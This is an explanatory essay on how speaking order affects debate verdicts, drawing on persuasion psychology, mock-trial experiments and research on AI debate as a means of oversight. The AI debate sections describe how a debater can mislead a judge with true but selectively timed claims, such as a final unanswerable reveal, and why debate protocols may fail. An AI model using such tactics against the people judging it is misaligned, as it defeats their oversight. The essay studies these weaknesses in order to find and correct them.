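Debaters may use their best material early and have less to add later. If second-round arguments have half the strength of first-round ones (0.3 instead of 0.6), the advantage of speaking last falls from 0.36 to about 0.27. The second round shrinks the first-round advantage to 49% of its size, or 0.176, and adds 0.09. A third round at a quarter of the original strength lowers the total to about 0.21.

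A single extra round can't reduce the advantage much more than this. If the two sides are equally matched in the second round, the advantage cannot fall below about 0.26, however strong their arguments are. If those arguments are stronger than about 0.53, the second round increases the advantage.

The timing also gives debaters a reason to save their stronger argument for the second round. When both sides do this, the advantage is 0.37 instead of 0.27. When only the opening side does, the judge's final belief in its claim rises from 0.37 to 0.49, because the opponent has only its weaker argument left to reply with.

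A weak final speech might hurt the side that makes it. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* discusses a version of the equation in which people expect an argument to reach a minimum strength. If a judge expects at least 0.3, an argument of strength 0.1 counts as evidence of strength 0.2 for the opponent. A debater with nothing left to add would therefore do better to give up the final speech.

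### When the opening side also closes

Suppose a debate has three speeches, the first for, the second against and the third for, each with strength 0.6. Belief rises to 0.80, falls to 0.32 and rises again to 0.73. The closing speech turns a clear loss into a clear win for the side in favor, but that side has also spoken twice and its opponent only once.

Most of that gain comes from speaking last. A side that speaks only once, after its opponent, finishes at 0.68, so speaking first as well adds only 0.05.

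To hold the amount of material constant, divide the favourable argument into two parts of strength 0.37. Delivered one after the other, they have the same effect as a single argument of 0.6. The final belief then depends on where the side places them:

| Favourable material | Final belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| All before the opponent speaks | 0.32 |
| Half before and half after | 0.54 |
| All after the opponent speaks | 0.68 |

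By this calculation, a side with a fixed amount to say should save all of it for the end. The equation leaves out how an opening speech might frame the dispute, so it probably undervalues that speech.

### Deciding at the end and losing attention

If the judge gives an opinion only after the last speech, the effect of extra rounds depends on how the judge forms that opinion. A judge who combines all the arguments into one value still ends at 0.5, however many rounds there are. The step-by-step figures still apply if the judge silently revises the opinion after each speech.

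Extra rounds matter more, and can reverse the order effect, if the judge uses the opening speech as an anchor and makes a single adjustment for the rest. In a two-round debate opened by the favourable side, belief first rises to 0.80. The other three speeches have values of −0.6, +0.6 and −0.6. If the judge averages them to −0.2, belief falls only to 0.64. When the unfavourable side opens, belief ends at 0.36. The order difference is −0.28, a primacy effect. In a one-round debate the same judge would show recency, because the only remaining speech counts in full.

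Loss of attention can also reverse it, as in the earlier one-round example with halved sensitivity. The next table gives the order difference for longer debates, assuming all arguments have strength 0.6 and sensitivity falls by the same percentage after each speech.

| Sensitivity kept from one speech to the next | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.36 | +0.42 | +0.43 |
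| 80% | +0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| 70% | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.17 |

If attention falls by 20% or 30% with each speech, longer debates reduce the last speaker's advantage. The prediction therefore depends on how quickly attention fades, and Pinsker's results with long series suggest that attention may hardly fade.

Judges might also stop paying attention suddenly. *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* describes a theory in which people gather evidence until they are sure enough and then ignore the rest. A judge who stops listening once belief passes 0.75 or falls below 0.25 would decide after the opening speech, so the opening side would win. If the limits were 0.85 and 0.15, the judge would hear everything and favour the side that closes. The paper tests this theory on perceptual decisions and finds that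 confirmation bias explains the primacy in its data better. Still, under this theory, judges who differ only in how sure they need to be could show opposite order effects.

Other evidence also suggests treating these numbers as illustrations. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis, concludes that order effects probably depend on the amount and type of information, whether people must rely on recall, and whether they are accountable for their judgment. It argues that the results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first speaker shifted the attitudes of all the debating models towards its own side in early rounds, but this influence had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

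### When nobody can answer the last argument

In the calculations above, the last speaker gains because of how the judge handles evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show that the last speaker can gain even when the judge applies Bayes' theorem correctly to everything the debaters reveal. They analyse a simple game called feature debate. A long list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, describes the world completely. The question asks for a quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on some of those features. The game runs as follows:

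1. Both debaters see every feature and announce their answers at the same time.
2. A random draw decides who argues first.
3. The debaters take turns for N rounds, and each reveals one new feature per turn. They have no reason to lie, because the judge can check a feature and penalise a false claim.
4. The judge calculates the expected answer, given the features revealed.
5. Each debater's score is the opponent's distance from the judge's estimate minus the debater's own distance.

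The judge has one blind spot, which is to treat the revealed features as if nobody had selected them to win.

Suppose the judge's estimate ends at 0.3 when the debater who wants a low answer argues last, and at 0.7 when the debater who wants a high answer does. Kovařík and Carey prove that, with a random order, any answer between these two limits is optimal. If the debaters answer 0.3 and 0.7, whichever debater argues last has an error of 0 and the opponent an error of 0.4, so the last debater scores +0.4. Their last-mover corollary generalizes this result to any two answers within the limits. If both sides argue optimally, the debater who argues second gains an expected score equal to the distance between the answers.

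A debater who knows no reply is coming can make a bolder claim. Since lying gives no advantage in this game, the bold claim is true but misleading. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. In the flooded-kitchen dispute, the landlord might reveal that the tenant signed a waiver for water damage. A later letter cancelled the waiver, and the tenant would produce that letter if given another turn. If the landlord reveals the waiver in the final turn, the judge never learns about the letter.

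The most extreme case is a question about whether an odd number of switches are on. The judge believes that almost all the switches are off, but they are all on. Each time a debater reveals another switch that is on, the judge assumes the rest are off and changes from a confident yes to a confident no, or back, so whoever speaks last wins.

Order has no effect when debaters play optimally and the features are independent pieces of evidence about the answer. Each side presents its N strongest arguments, and their combined weight is the same in either order. The last-mover advantage also disappears when the debate has enough rounds for one debater to reveal every relevant feature alone, such as three rounds for a question that depends on three features. Extra rounds can therefore remove the advantage completely in feature debate, where the relevant facts run out, but not in the belief-adjustment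 calculation, where each side always has another argument of the same strength.

### Reversing the order as a test

Kovařík and Carey use the last-mover advantage as a diagnostic. If reversing the order of argument changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably far from reliably producing the truth. In the example, the estimate could end at 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the order. The true answer must be at least 0.2 away from one of these estimates, so the largest possible error is at least half the gap between them.

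This test needs no answer key, so researchers can use it on exactly the questions for which people want AI debate.

A judge's estimate can be wrong even if it changes little when the debaters' order is reversed. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a claim is true only if six conditions all hold, and each debater has five turns. The opponent avoids mentioning any of the conditions, so the honest debater can establish only five. If the judge considers the claim practically impossible until all six are established, the estimate stays at 0 in both orders. There is no order effect, but the correct answer is 1, so the error is as large as possible.

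A large change can also come from the judge's first impression. Kovařík and Carey note that realistic debates may favour the first speaker through anchoring and framing, and readers in Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment chose the first speaker about six times in ten. If first impressions cause the change, the verdict is still unreliable, but giving the opening side another reply may not fix it.

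### Random order and simultaneous turns

A fixed order gives one debater a lasting advantage. In feature debate with limits of 0.3 and 0.7, a debater who always argues second can gain 0.2 on average by choosing one of the two limits at random as an answer. Randomizing the order makes the game fair before the order is drawn, but does not make the judge less sensitive to order.

In the belief-adjustment model, if the correct side has an argument of strength 0.6 and the wrong side has one of 0.4, the judge's belief in the correct answer ends at 0.48 when the correct side speaks first and at 0.72 when it speaks last. The correct side therefore wins only when it speaks last. Randomizing the order lets each side speak last equally often, but the correct side still wins only half its debates, as it would if the judge tossed a coin.

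When judges differ, speaking order determines only some verdicts. If a side wins 60% of verdicts when it speaks last and 40% when it speaks first, it wins 50% overall when the order is random. At least one verdict in five would still have been different if the order had been reversed.

Irving and colleagues suggest playing two debates on each question, with each side speaking first in one, and then judging which side did better overall. In the example with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, the two final beliefs average 0.60, and the correct side wins. For one round and a judge who starts at 0.5, the average always equals 0.5 plus half the difference in strength, so the order effect cancels. The judge has to give scores, because two opposite verdicts would only produce a tie. The second debate also doubles the amount of material to judge.

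They also consider a handicap like komi, the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go to offset the first player's advantage. In a debate, the right handicap would depend on the strength of the arguments. With two arguments of strength 0.6, the last speaker finishes 0.18 above an even split, but with two of strength 0.2, only 0.02 above. A handicap of 0.18 would make the last speaker lose every debate between the weaker pair.

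Simultaneous turns prevent either debater from having the last word. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequential format, in which the second debater sees the first debater's argument from the current round before answering, and a simultaneous format, in which both see only the arguments from earlier rounds. In the simultaneous format, neither debater can answer the other's final argument, so both can close with a bold claim. This makes the contest equal but leaves the judge with two unanswered claims instead of one. Irving and colleagues add that simultaneous debates may be noisier and harder for AI systems to learn. The format may also suit some debaters better than others. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), GPT-4o did better in simultaneous debates and Gemini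 2.0 Flash in sequential ones, although the overall ranking of models barely changed.

Even when two debaters write at the same time, the judge must read one argument before the other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore had model judges assess each simultaneous debate twice, with the order of the debaters in the transcript swapped the second time. Kenton and colleagues instead generated a new debate for the reverse order, so the arguments could change along with the order.

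Average accuracy can hide a remaining order effect. Suppose the correct side wins 90% of debates when it speaks last and 70% when it speaks first. If the order is random, judges are right 80% of the time, the same as if the correct side won 80% of debates regardless of order. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debates and concluded that the second debater's extra reply was unimportant. But we would also expect equal average accuracy if that reply helped correct and incorrect debaters by the same amount.

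## Persuasion experiments with two opposing messages

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested the effect of speaking order outside the courtroom. They give people the same two messages, one for a proposal and one against it, reverse the order for half of them, and then compare the two groups' attitudes.

### The law of primacy

In 1925 the psychologist F. H. Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion", which held that the side people hear first influences them more than the second. Lund gave college students arguments for and against equal political rights, protective tariffs and monogamous marriage. According to *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* (2016), the students rated their attitudes at the start, after the first side's arguments and after the second's. On all three issues, the first side had the larger effect on their final ratings.

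This result fits poorly with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency when people give an opinion after each side. The classroom setting may explain the result. Cohen (1964) reports in *The Communication* that an instructor presented both sides to the students. The students may have tried harder to learn the opening material, and may have felt bound by the first opinion they gave.

Later experiments often found a recency effect instead. In 1950 Cromwell tested arguments about whether the US government should provide universal medical care and whether it should require arbitration of labour disputes. When both sides' arguments were strong, the side that came second had more influence. When both were weak, order had no effect. The belief-adjustment equation, published four decades later, predicts a similar pattern, with only a small order effect when both arguments are weak.

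In the 1957 Yale volume, Hovland and Mandell gave half their participants the favourable arguments first and the other half the unfavourable ones. Like Lund, they asked for opinions after each side. A few groups showed primacy, but most showed recency, so asking for opinions between the two sides can't alone explain why their results differed from Lund's. Hovland and Mandell also noted that the early studies used different attitude scales and topics of different relevance to the audience, and they concluded that the law of primacy does not always hold.

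Another experiment in the volume tested the effect of public commitment. Participants read one side of an issue without knowing that the other side would follow. Half then wrote their opinions for publication, while the rest wrote theirs anonymously. Cohen reports that the later message had less effect on those who had written for publication, which is a primacy effect. Writing an anonymous opinion did not weaken the later message. The researchers thought that people who had stated their opinions publicly wanted others to see them as consistent and honest. Taking a show of hands rather than a secret ballot after the opening speech might therefore help the opening side.

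Luchins gave readers two descriptions of a stranger, one portraying an introvert and the other an extrovert. The description they read first had more influence on their impressions. But when Luchins warned readers beforehand that first impressions can mislead, the second description had more influence. Giving the warning between the descriptions also produced this recency effect. Having readers do arithmetic between the descriptions produced a weaker one. These readers were reconciling two parts of a single account rather than choosing between opponents. People who come to hear a debate already expect a second side, so they may need less of a warning.

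Primacy can also fade as people judge more cases. Anderson and Barrios gave people a series of descriptions, each with a favourable and an unfavourable part. Primacy was strong at first but weakened as the series went on. Participants may have become better at judging each description as a whole, or they may have lost interest. In either case, an experiment with a single pair of messages may overstate primacy among people who make such judgements regularly.

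By the mid-1960s, researchers had found many variables that influence order effects but had no successful theory to unite them. Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966), in *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, proposed a system in which some variables tend to produce primacy and others recency. Unless such a system specifies how strong each variable's influence is, researchers can explain any result afterwards by saying that one variable outweighed another.

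### Delays between the messages and before the judgment

In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave college students the plaintiff's and the defendant's arguments in a suit for damages, a subject the students knew little about and had no settled opinion on. They varied the order of the two sides and presented them either back to back or a week apart. The students gave their judgment either immediately after the second side or a week later.

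Miller and Campbell started from the fact that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Each message has its own forgetting curve, which starts when people hear it. The figures below are only an illustration of how the two curves interact. Suppose people retain 1/(1 + *t*) of a message after *t* days, so that half remains after one day and an eighth after a week. Suppose also that the first message is an hour older than the second when people hear them back to back.

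| Time between messages | Delay before judgment | Earlier message retained | Later message retained | Later message's lead, in points | Lead after a 5-point bonus for the earlier message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 96.0% | 100.0% | +4.0 | −1.0 |
| None | One week | 12.4% | 12.5% | +0.1 | −4.9 |
| One week | None | 12.5% | 100.0% | +87.5 | +82.5 |
| One week | One week | 6.7% | 12.5% | +5.8 | +0.8 |

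When people hear the two messages a week apart and judge right after the second, the later message has a large advantage, because they have forgotten most of the earlier message and almost none of the later one. If they wait another week before judging, the advantage shrinks, because both messages are by then on the flatter part of the forgetting curve. If the messages came back to back, the advantage almost disappears.

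However, with forgetting alone, the earlier message can draw level with the later one but never get ahead. Miller and Campbell found significant recency when a week separated the messages and students judged immediately, as the curves predict. But when the messages came back to back and students judged a week later, the side heard first had the advantage. They concluded that a primacy effect may always be present but is often hidden by recency. The last column of the table adds such an effect as a constant bonus for the first message.

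This could explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Most had used back-to-back messages and an immediate judgment, the conditions in the table's first row, where the two tendencies nearly cancel and small differences between experiments can produce either primacy or recency. But a hidden primacy effect is hard to refute, because a theory that doesn't specify the size of the effect can fit any amount of recency.

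Accounts also differ on how one message might interfere with memory of the other. According to *Primacy/Recency Effects*, the earlier message interferes with the processing of one that immediately follows it, which should produce primacy. Cohen, however, argues from research on memory that the earlier message is probably at its greatest disadvantage when the two are presented back to back.

Miller and Campbell also tested what the students remembered and found that it did not explain their change in attitude. Chester Insko's 1964 experiment was one of the few others that compared learning with attitude change directly. These experiments gave surprisingly little support to the idea that a message persuades people only as long as they remember it. Cohen concludes that coming first makes a statement easier to believe rather than easier to remember. People readily accept one side when they haven't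 heard the other, and then become more critical of whatever comes next. The timing of the messages may still matter, perhaps because something other than memory of the arguments fades.

### Careful thought and the grouping of arguments

Later researchers asked whether order effects depend on how much people think about the messages. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) reported two experiments that varied the order of opposing messages and how personally relevant the topic was to participants. The first message had more influence on final judgments when the situation encouraged people to think hard about the messages, and the second had more influence when it did not. They argued that differences in how much people thought could also explain the conflicting results of earlier studies.

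The usual explanation is that people who think hard form an opinion early, then look for support for it and discount opposing arguments. People who think less may not form an opinion until someone asks for one, and then they rely on whatever is freshest in their minds. If this is right, thinking harder does not necessarily make people judge more fairly.

Hogarth and Einhorn also assumed that people often form an early opinion, but in their model it leads to recency because opposing evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. In Haugtvedt and Wegener's account, the early opinion instead gives people a position to defend.

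Some researchers have measured motivation with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In Qiu and Wang's (2011) study of positive and negative online reviews, consumers with high scores showed primacy and those with low scores showed recency, a pattern that researchers had also found among mock jurors. In *Need for cognition and the primacy effect*, Potter (2002) reported results that mostly failed to support the predictions, but did find a tentative sign of the proposed mechanism. Among participants who had no opportunity to think, those with a high need for cognition were more likely to interpret ambiguous behaviour as consistent with the first set of information.

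In 2001, Petty, Tormala, Wegener and colleagues showed that the effect of motivation can reverse. Participants in their two studies read arguments for and against a hypothetical exam policy. Some saw the arguments "chunked", meaning grouped into labelled categories for each side, while others saw them ungrouped. The researchers also varied the order of the arguments, and examined motivation through personal relevance in one study and need for cognition in the other.

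| Format | Readers more prone to primacy | Readers more prone to recency |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled groups | Highly motivated to think | Less motivated to think |
| No labelled groups | Less motivated to think | Highly motivated to think |

The entries compare the two kinds of reader, and some groups may not have shown a significant order effect on their own.

Labels may matter because they mark where one side's case ends. A careful reader can form an opinion at that point and use it to resist the other side's case. Without labels, the careful reader has no obvious point at which to decide, and so may keep revising until the last argument, as in step-by-step judgment, and end up closer to the side that came last. A less motivated reader might settle on an impression from the first few arguments and pay little attention to the rest. Careful thought could therefore lead to primacy when the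 arguments are labeled and recency when they are not.

Being willing to think is also different from being able to combine a lot of information. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* tested both in 32 university students, who read about compulsory voting and genetically engineered food. Each topic had four arguments in favour on one screen and four against on another, and students could not return to an earlier screen. Each student saw the favourable arguments first for one topic and last for the other.

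Overall, the students showed a recency effect, with attitude change differing between the two orders by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was about one point among students with low scores for vocabulary and reading comprehension, while those with high scores showed no significant order effect. Need for cognition made no significant difference, even though the arguments came in separate blocks, but with only 32 students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate influence.

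Students with lower verbal ability also remembered relatively more of the later arguments, which suggests they had trouble keeping the earlier side in mind while reading the later one. But recall scores did not predict the size of the order effect. The recall test supplied headings for each issue, which may have helped students retrieve arguments they did not have in mind when they gave their opinions.

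### A question between the messages

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,124 people who believed that homeopathy works. Those who received both messages read one text about individual studies that supported homeopathy and another about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, they rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text.

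The share of participants who ended up saying that homeopathy does not work was 16 percentage points higher in the first experiment when the consensus came last, and 15 points higher in the second. The third experiment, for which the researchers preregistered their main hypothesis and planned analysis, confirmed the effect with a difference of 18 points. When the researchers ran both orders without a rating between the texts, the difference was −3 points, which was not significant. The order effect thus depended on asking for a rating halfway through.

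The researchers explain this by people's desire to be consistent. In the third experiment, participants who had just read the favourable studies rated the trustworthiness of the research 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who had just read the consensus. Having said that they trusted the research, they may have found it harder to dismiss when it contradicted them. Participants who changed their minds about homeopathy also tended to keep their trust ratings stable, while those who kept their belief tended to lower theirs. But under the belief-adjustment model, the effect could instead arise because a rating halfway through encourages people to judge step by step, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

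In the Yale experiment, stating an opinion halfway through helped the opening side, but here a rating helped the closing side. The difference may come from what people committed to. The Yale participants publicly took a position on the issue, which the later message opposed. The homeopathy supporters expressed trust in a body of research, and the later message relied on that research. The effect of a question between speeches may therefore depend on whether people judge who is right or how much they trust a source.

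The two homeopathy messages were not evenly matched, because one described isolated studies and the other described all the available evidence. All the participants also began on the same side, so the results may not apply to undecided people who hear two equally strong cases.

Other recent experiments have given mixed results. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (Wang and Huang, 2024) reports a recency effect in an experiment about in-person classes during the pandemic. A message that challenged people's views changed their beliefs more when it followed one that supported those views. Xu and Petty (2024) found that acknowledging the audience's own view worked better at the end of a message than at the beginning. They measured how open people said they were to the other side, not whether they changed their minds. The version that began with the acknowledgement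 also told readers in advance that it would argue for face masks.

### Adding replies

In these experiments, an audience's judgment can depend on conditions that the organiser of a debate controls. Most debates have little time between speeches and an immediate verdict, and Miller and Campbell's two tendencies nearly cancel under those conditions. One long speech from each side resembles Petty and colleagues' labelled groups, so careful judges would tend to favour the side that speaks first. Many short alternating turns may resemble the ungrouped format, which would lead those judges to favour the side that speaks last. However, these experiments did not compare the two formats with live speakers.

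Recency could be stronger when the second message seems to answer the first. In the compulsory voting and genetic engineering texts, each argument had a direct counterargument on the other side. The researchers suggest that this structure may make whichever side comes last seem to refute the earlier one, regardless of how much the reader enjoys thinking.

The opening side can also answer objections before its opponent raises them. In a 1953 experiment that Cohen describes, Lumsdaine and Janis told people that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. Some heard only supporting arguments, and others also heard opposing ones. A week later, half of each group heard a message arguing the opposite. Those who had already heard both sides resisted it better. An opening speaker who anticipates the reply may weaken the advantage of speaking last, but cannot do so in an experiment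 with two one-sided messages.

Where a speaker raises objections may also matter. Janis and Feierabend tested a civil defence pamphlet that contained arguments on both sides, and readers were more willing to volunteer when the favourable arguments came first. Cohen limits the advice to put favourable arguments first to cases where the communicator has authority and the objections are not already prominent in the audience's mind. If an opponent is certain to raise an objection, the speaker may gain less from putting it last.

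Most of these experiments concerned questions of policy or values with no agreed answer. They measured which side gained from speaking order, but not whether the audience ended up with a more accurate belief. The homeopathy experiments did measure accuracy, and found that when people gave a rating between the two texts, they were more likely to reach the correct conclusion if the scientific consensus came last.

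## Mock trials that change the order of the two sides

In a mock trial, participants act as jurors or judges in a staged or written case. They usually have to give a verdict as well as an opinion, and the prosecution loses if they have reasonable doubt.

Some mock-trial studies reverse the two cases, so that one group gets the prosecution's evidence first and another gets the defence's first. Others keep the usual structure of a trial and move single witnesses or pieces of evidence within it. Suppose a prosecutor has one strong witness and one weak one, and more jurors convict when the strong witness testifies first. Researchers would call this primacy because the earlier evidence had more influence. But the prosecution spoke before the defence in both versions, so the result does not show that speaking first helps a side, which researchers can test only by reversing the cases.

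### Reversing the two cases

In a 1968 experiment, 160 undergraduates read excerpts from a jury trial, with either the prosecution or the defence first. Their opinions favoured the side they read last, and they remembered that side better.

Four years later, Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli reversed the order of the two sides and varied the order of evidence within each side, from weak to strong or from strong to weak. In a review of earlier work in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) report that the study found significant recency effects in three of its four conditions.

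Stone's 1969 experiment, which the same review describes, found primacy. Participants read both cases, marked a tentative verdict after each, and then heard a forceful closing speech from the prosecution. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency here, but the closing speech complicates the comparison. When the defence went first, the speech came straight after the prosecution's own case, so it may have added less than when it came straight after the defence's case.

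Insko (1962) found that whether the order effect favors the first or second side can depend on what the speeches contain. Some speeches argued only for their own side, while others also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. When only one side dealt with the opposing evidence, that side gained, whether it spoke first or second. In a real debate, the side that speaks last can answer its opponent more easily.

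Engel and colleagues ran two experiments using a case in which a company accuses an employee, Hans, of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, an eyewitness is confident of having seen Hans at the scene, and someone noticed a car like his there. But another witness saw Hans soon afterwards in a place that would have been hard to reach in that time. Participants read twelve pieces of information on a screen and could not go back.

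The first experiment, with 221 people, compared a mixed order with one in which all the incriminating evidence came first. The conviction rates, as Stetson University quotes them from the published version, were 40% with the mixed order and 32% with the incriminating evidence first. This difference was not statistically significant, but participants' estimates of the probability of guilt differed significantly, by about 12 points among those who gave no opinion halfway through.

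The second experiment, with 332 people, added the reverse order. The regression results imply that about 30% convicted when the defence's evidence came last, 43% when the evidence was mixed, and 56% when the prosecution's evidence came last. This is a large recency effect of about 26 percentage points. The group sizes imply a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 39 points.

A Bayesian calculation from the evidence in the first experiment put the probability of Hans's guilt above 99.9%, so recency moved the participants who read the defence's evidence last further from the best-supported answer. If Hans had been innocent, the same effect would have moved them closer to the truth.

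Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Law and order effects*, gave 407 law students a murder case with incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. They expected primacy because they thought students would form an early belief and then resist evidence against it. But the students' ratings of the likelihood of guilt showed recency, and their conviction rates did not depend on order. A yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a rating, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on convictions. Even if the 407 students had been split into only two equal groups, the experiment would have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in conviction rates about half the time.

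Most participants in mock trials are students or other people without legal experience. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people in Poland. Each person read summaries of six real criminal cases, three with the incriminating half first and three with the exonerating half first, and rated the suspect's guilt. All four groups showed recency. The effect was weaker among the professionals, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

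The experiment also has weaknesses. One of the researchers, an attorney, recruited the professionals through personal contacts. Participants read the booklets unsupervised, probably at home, so the researchers could not check that they read the two halves in the intended order. However, the researchers found the same order effect with psychology students in a supervised setting.

The order of closing speeches may have a different effect from the order of evidence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, asked 475 law students in Germany to sentence a defendant who had killed someone with a glass bottle in a bar. The students all read the same case file and knew that the defendant was guilty of manslaughter. The researchers changed only the prison sentence each side asked for and the order of the two closing speeches.

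When the prosecution asked for a sentence 48 months longer and the defence's demand stayed the same, the average sentence rose by about 13 months. When the defence lowered its demand by 48 months, the average fell by about 18 months. The order of the two sides made almost no difference. Averaged over the three pairs of demands, the sentence was 0.2 months shorter when the prosecution spoke last, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 months either way. The average sentence was about 92 months, so this experiment rules out a large order effect much more firmly than a small study with a non-significant result would.

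The table compares results where the difference between the two orders is available. A positive number means the prosecution did better when its material came last.

| Experiment | Who judged | Measure | Order difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment | 208 people | Conviction rate | +26 points |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 40 lay people | Rating of guilt | +21% of the scale |
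| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 40 judges | Rating of guilt | +14% of the scale |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 18 prosecutors | Rating of guilt | +12% of the scale |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 22 attorneys | Rating of guilt | +8% of the scale |
| Imhoff and Nickolaus | 475 law students | Prison sentence | −0.2 months |

Wojciechowski and colleagues also describe a smaller effect from a 2002 experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen, which paired a strong prosecution case with a weak defence. Participants put the probability of guilt at 72% when the defence came last and 75% when the prosecution did. The belief-adjustment equation predicts a small gap like this when one side's case is weak.

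### Moving evidence within a trial

By the early 1980s, Thibaut and Walker were claiming that recency pervades criminal trials. D. C. Pennington (not Nancy Pennington, who studied how jurors build stories from evidence) objected in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982) that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom procedure adequately. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial but varied the order of the witnesses and the order of each witness's testimony. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses testified first and began with the strongest parts of their testimony.

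Most later experiments of this type found recency. Norman Anderson had found it in 1959 among people who revised their opinions repeatedly as they read prosecution and defence evidence, and Furnham reported the same result in 1986. In Costabile and Klein (2005), mock jurors convicted more often when a critical piece of incriminating evidence came from the last witness than from the first. The effect appeared whether or not the evidence was legally admissible, so jurors may have trouble ignoring late evidence even when they should.

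The strength of the last piece of evidence also matters. *The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts* (2021) describes experiments in which people read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. They convicted more often when the last piece was strong than when it was weak. In two of the studies the fingerprint evidence was strong and the DNA evidence weak, and in another the researchers reversed this, so the result does not depend on people trusting one kind of evidence more. In a final study, the researchers used a different trial with six pieces of evidence and tested specifically for primacy, but again found recency.

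If all the evidence in these trials pointed towards guilt, the belief-adjustment model in evaluation mode would predict no order effect. The averaging rule that Schlottmann uses fits better, because a weak final item pulls the average down. A prosecutor who ends with a minor point could therefore weaken the effect of a stronger earlier one.

For *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making*, Enescu and Kuhn (2012) sent a filmed trial to 1,831 Swiss criminal judges. A forensic expert, an eyewitness and an alibi witness testified in every possible order. The judges convicted significantly less often when the defence witness testified last. Enescu and Kuhn attribute the recency effect to the defence witness alone, so the result does not show that witnesses in general gain from testifying last. The judges' ratings of how much each piece of evidence proved did not explain which piece gained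 from its position.

### How an early opinion changes the evidence

The belief-adjustment model treats the strength of an argument as fixed once a person has judged it. Research suggests that people also revise that judgement through coherence shifts, in which they start to favour a conclusion and then rate the evidence for it as stronger and the evidence against it as weaker.

*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) gives the example of a juror who learns that fingerprints point to the defendant. If the fingerprints show guilt, the defendant's alibi can't be true, so the juror becomes more sceptical of the alibi. A juror who hears a convincing alibi first may instead start to doubt the fingerprints. A new conclusion can also change how the juror sees earlier evidence.

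In 1999, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon measured how people's ratings of evidence change as they reach a verdict. Participants first rated pieces of evidence in short, unrelated stories, such as how likely it was that an eyewitness had identified the right person. They then read a trial containing the same kinds of evidence, said which way they were leaning, and rated each piece again. They rated the evidence a third time after giving a verdict. Their first ratings were largely unrelated to each other, but by the end they formed a consistent case for guilt or innocence. About half the participants convicted and half acquitted, yet nearly all reported the highest or second-highest level of confidence.

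In Holyoak and Simon's method, everyone reads the same evidence in the same order, so a coherence shift could come from the way a particular trial unfolds. Carbone tested 306 mock jurors, randomising the order of the evidence and which side each piece favoured, and still found coherence shifts. An early leaning towards guilt or innocence also biased how participants read later, ambiguous evidence. Participants were unaware that their views of the evidence had changed, and the shifts were no smaller when Carbone asked them to justify their decisions or to play devil's advocate with each piece of evidence.

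Carbone's other two studies produced weaker results. In one, practising public defenders showed no coherence shifts. Their experience may protect them, but they were also thinking about plea bargaining instead of giving a juror's verdict. The other study varied the timing of the defence's case. Jurors who acquitted showed slightly smaller shifts when they read the defence's case immediately after the prosecution's than after a delay, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

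Coherence shifts may help the side that speaks first, since it has the first chance to give the judge a leaning, but they may not help both sides equally. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe research suggesting that an early belief in guilt biases people more than an early belief in innocence. In experiments by Charman and colleagues, for example, DNA evidence pointing to guilt had more influence on how people judged a later alibi than DNA evidence pointing to innocence did. If this applies generally, the prosecution has more to gain from speaking first than the defence does.

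But Engel and colleagues measured coherence shifts and order effects in the same experiments and found a recency effect. They asked participants to rate the evidence in a neutral context before the case and again after the verdict. On average, ratings moved towards the verdict by 4% of the scale in the first experiment and 5% in the second, and the order of the evidence did not affect the size of the shift. Participants changed their view of the evidence to fit their verdict, which more often favoured the side they had read last.

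Some participants in the second experiment also had to say halfway through whether they were leaning towards a guilty verdict. Their answers followed the evidence they had seen so far, but their final judgments went the other way.

| Order of evidence | Leaning towards guilt halfway | Final estimate of guilt | Final convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
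| Exonerating first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

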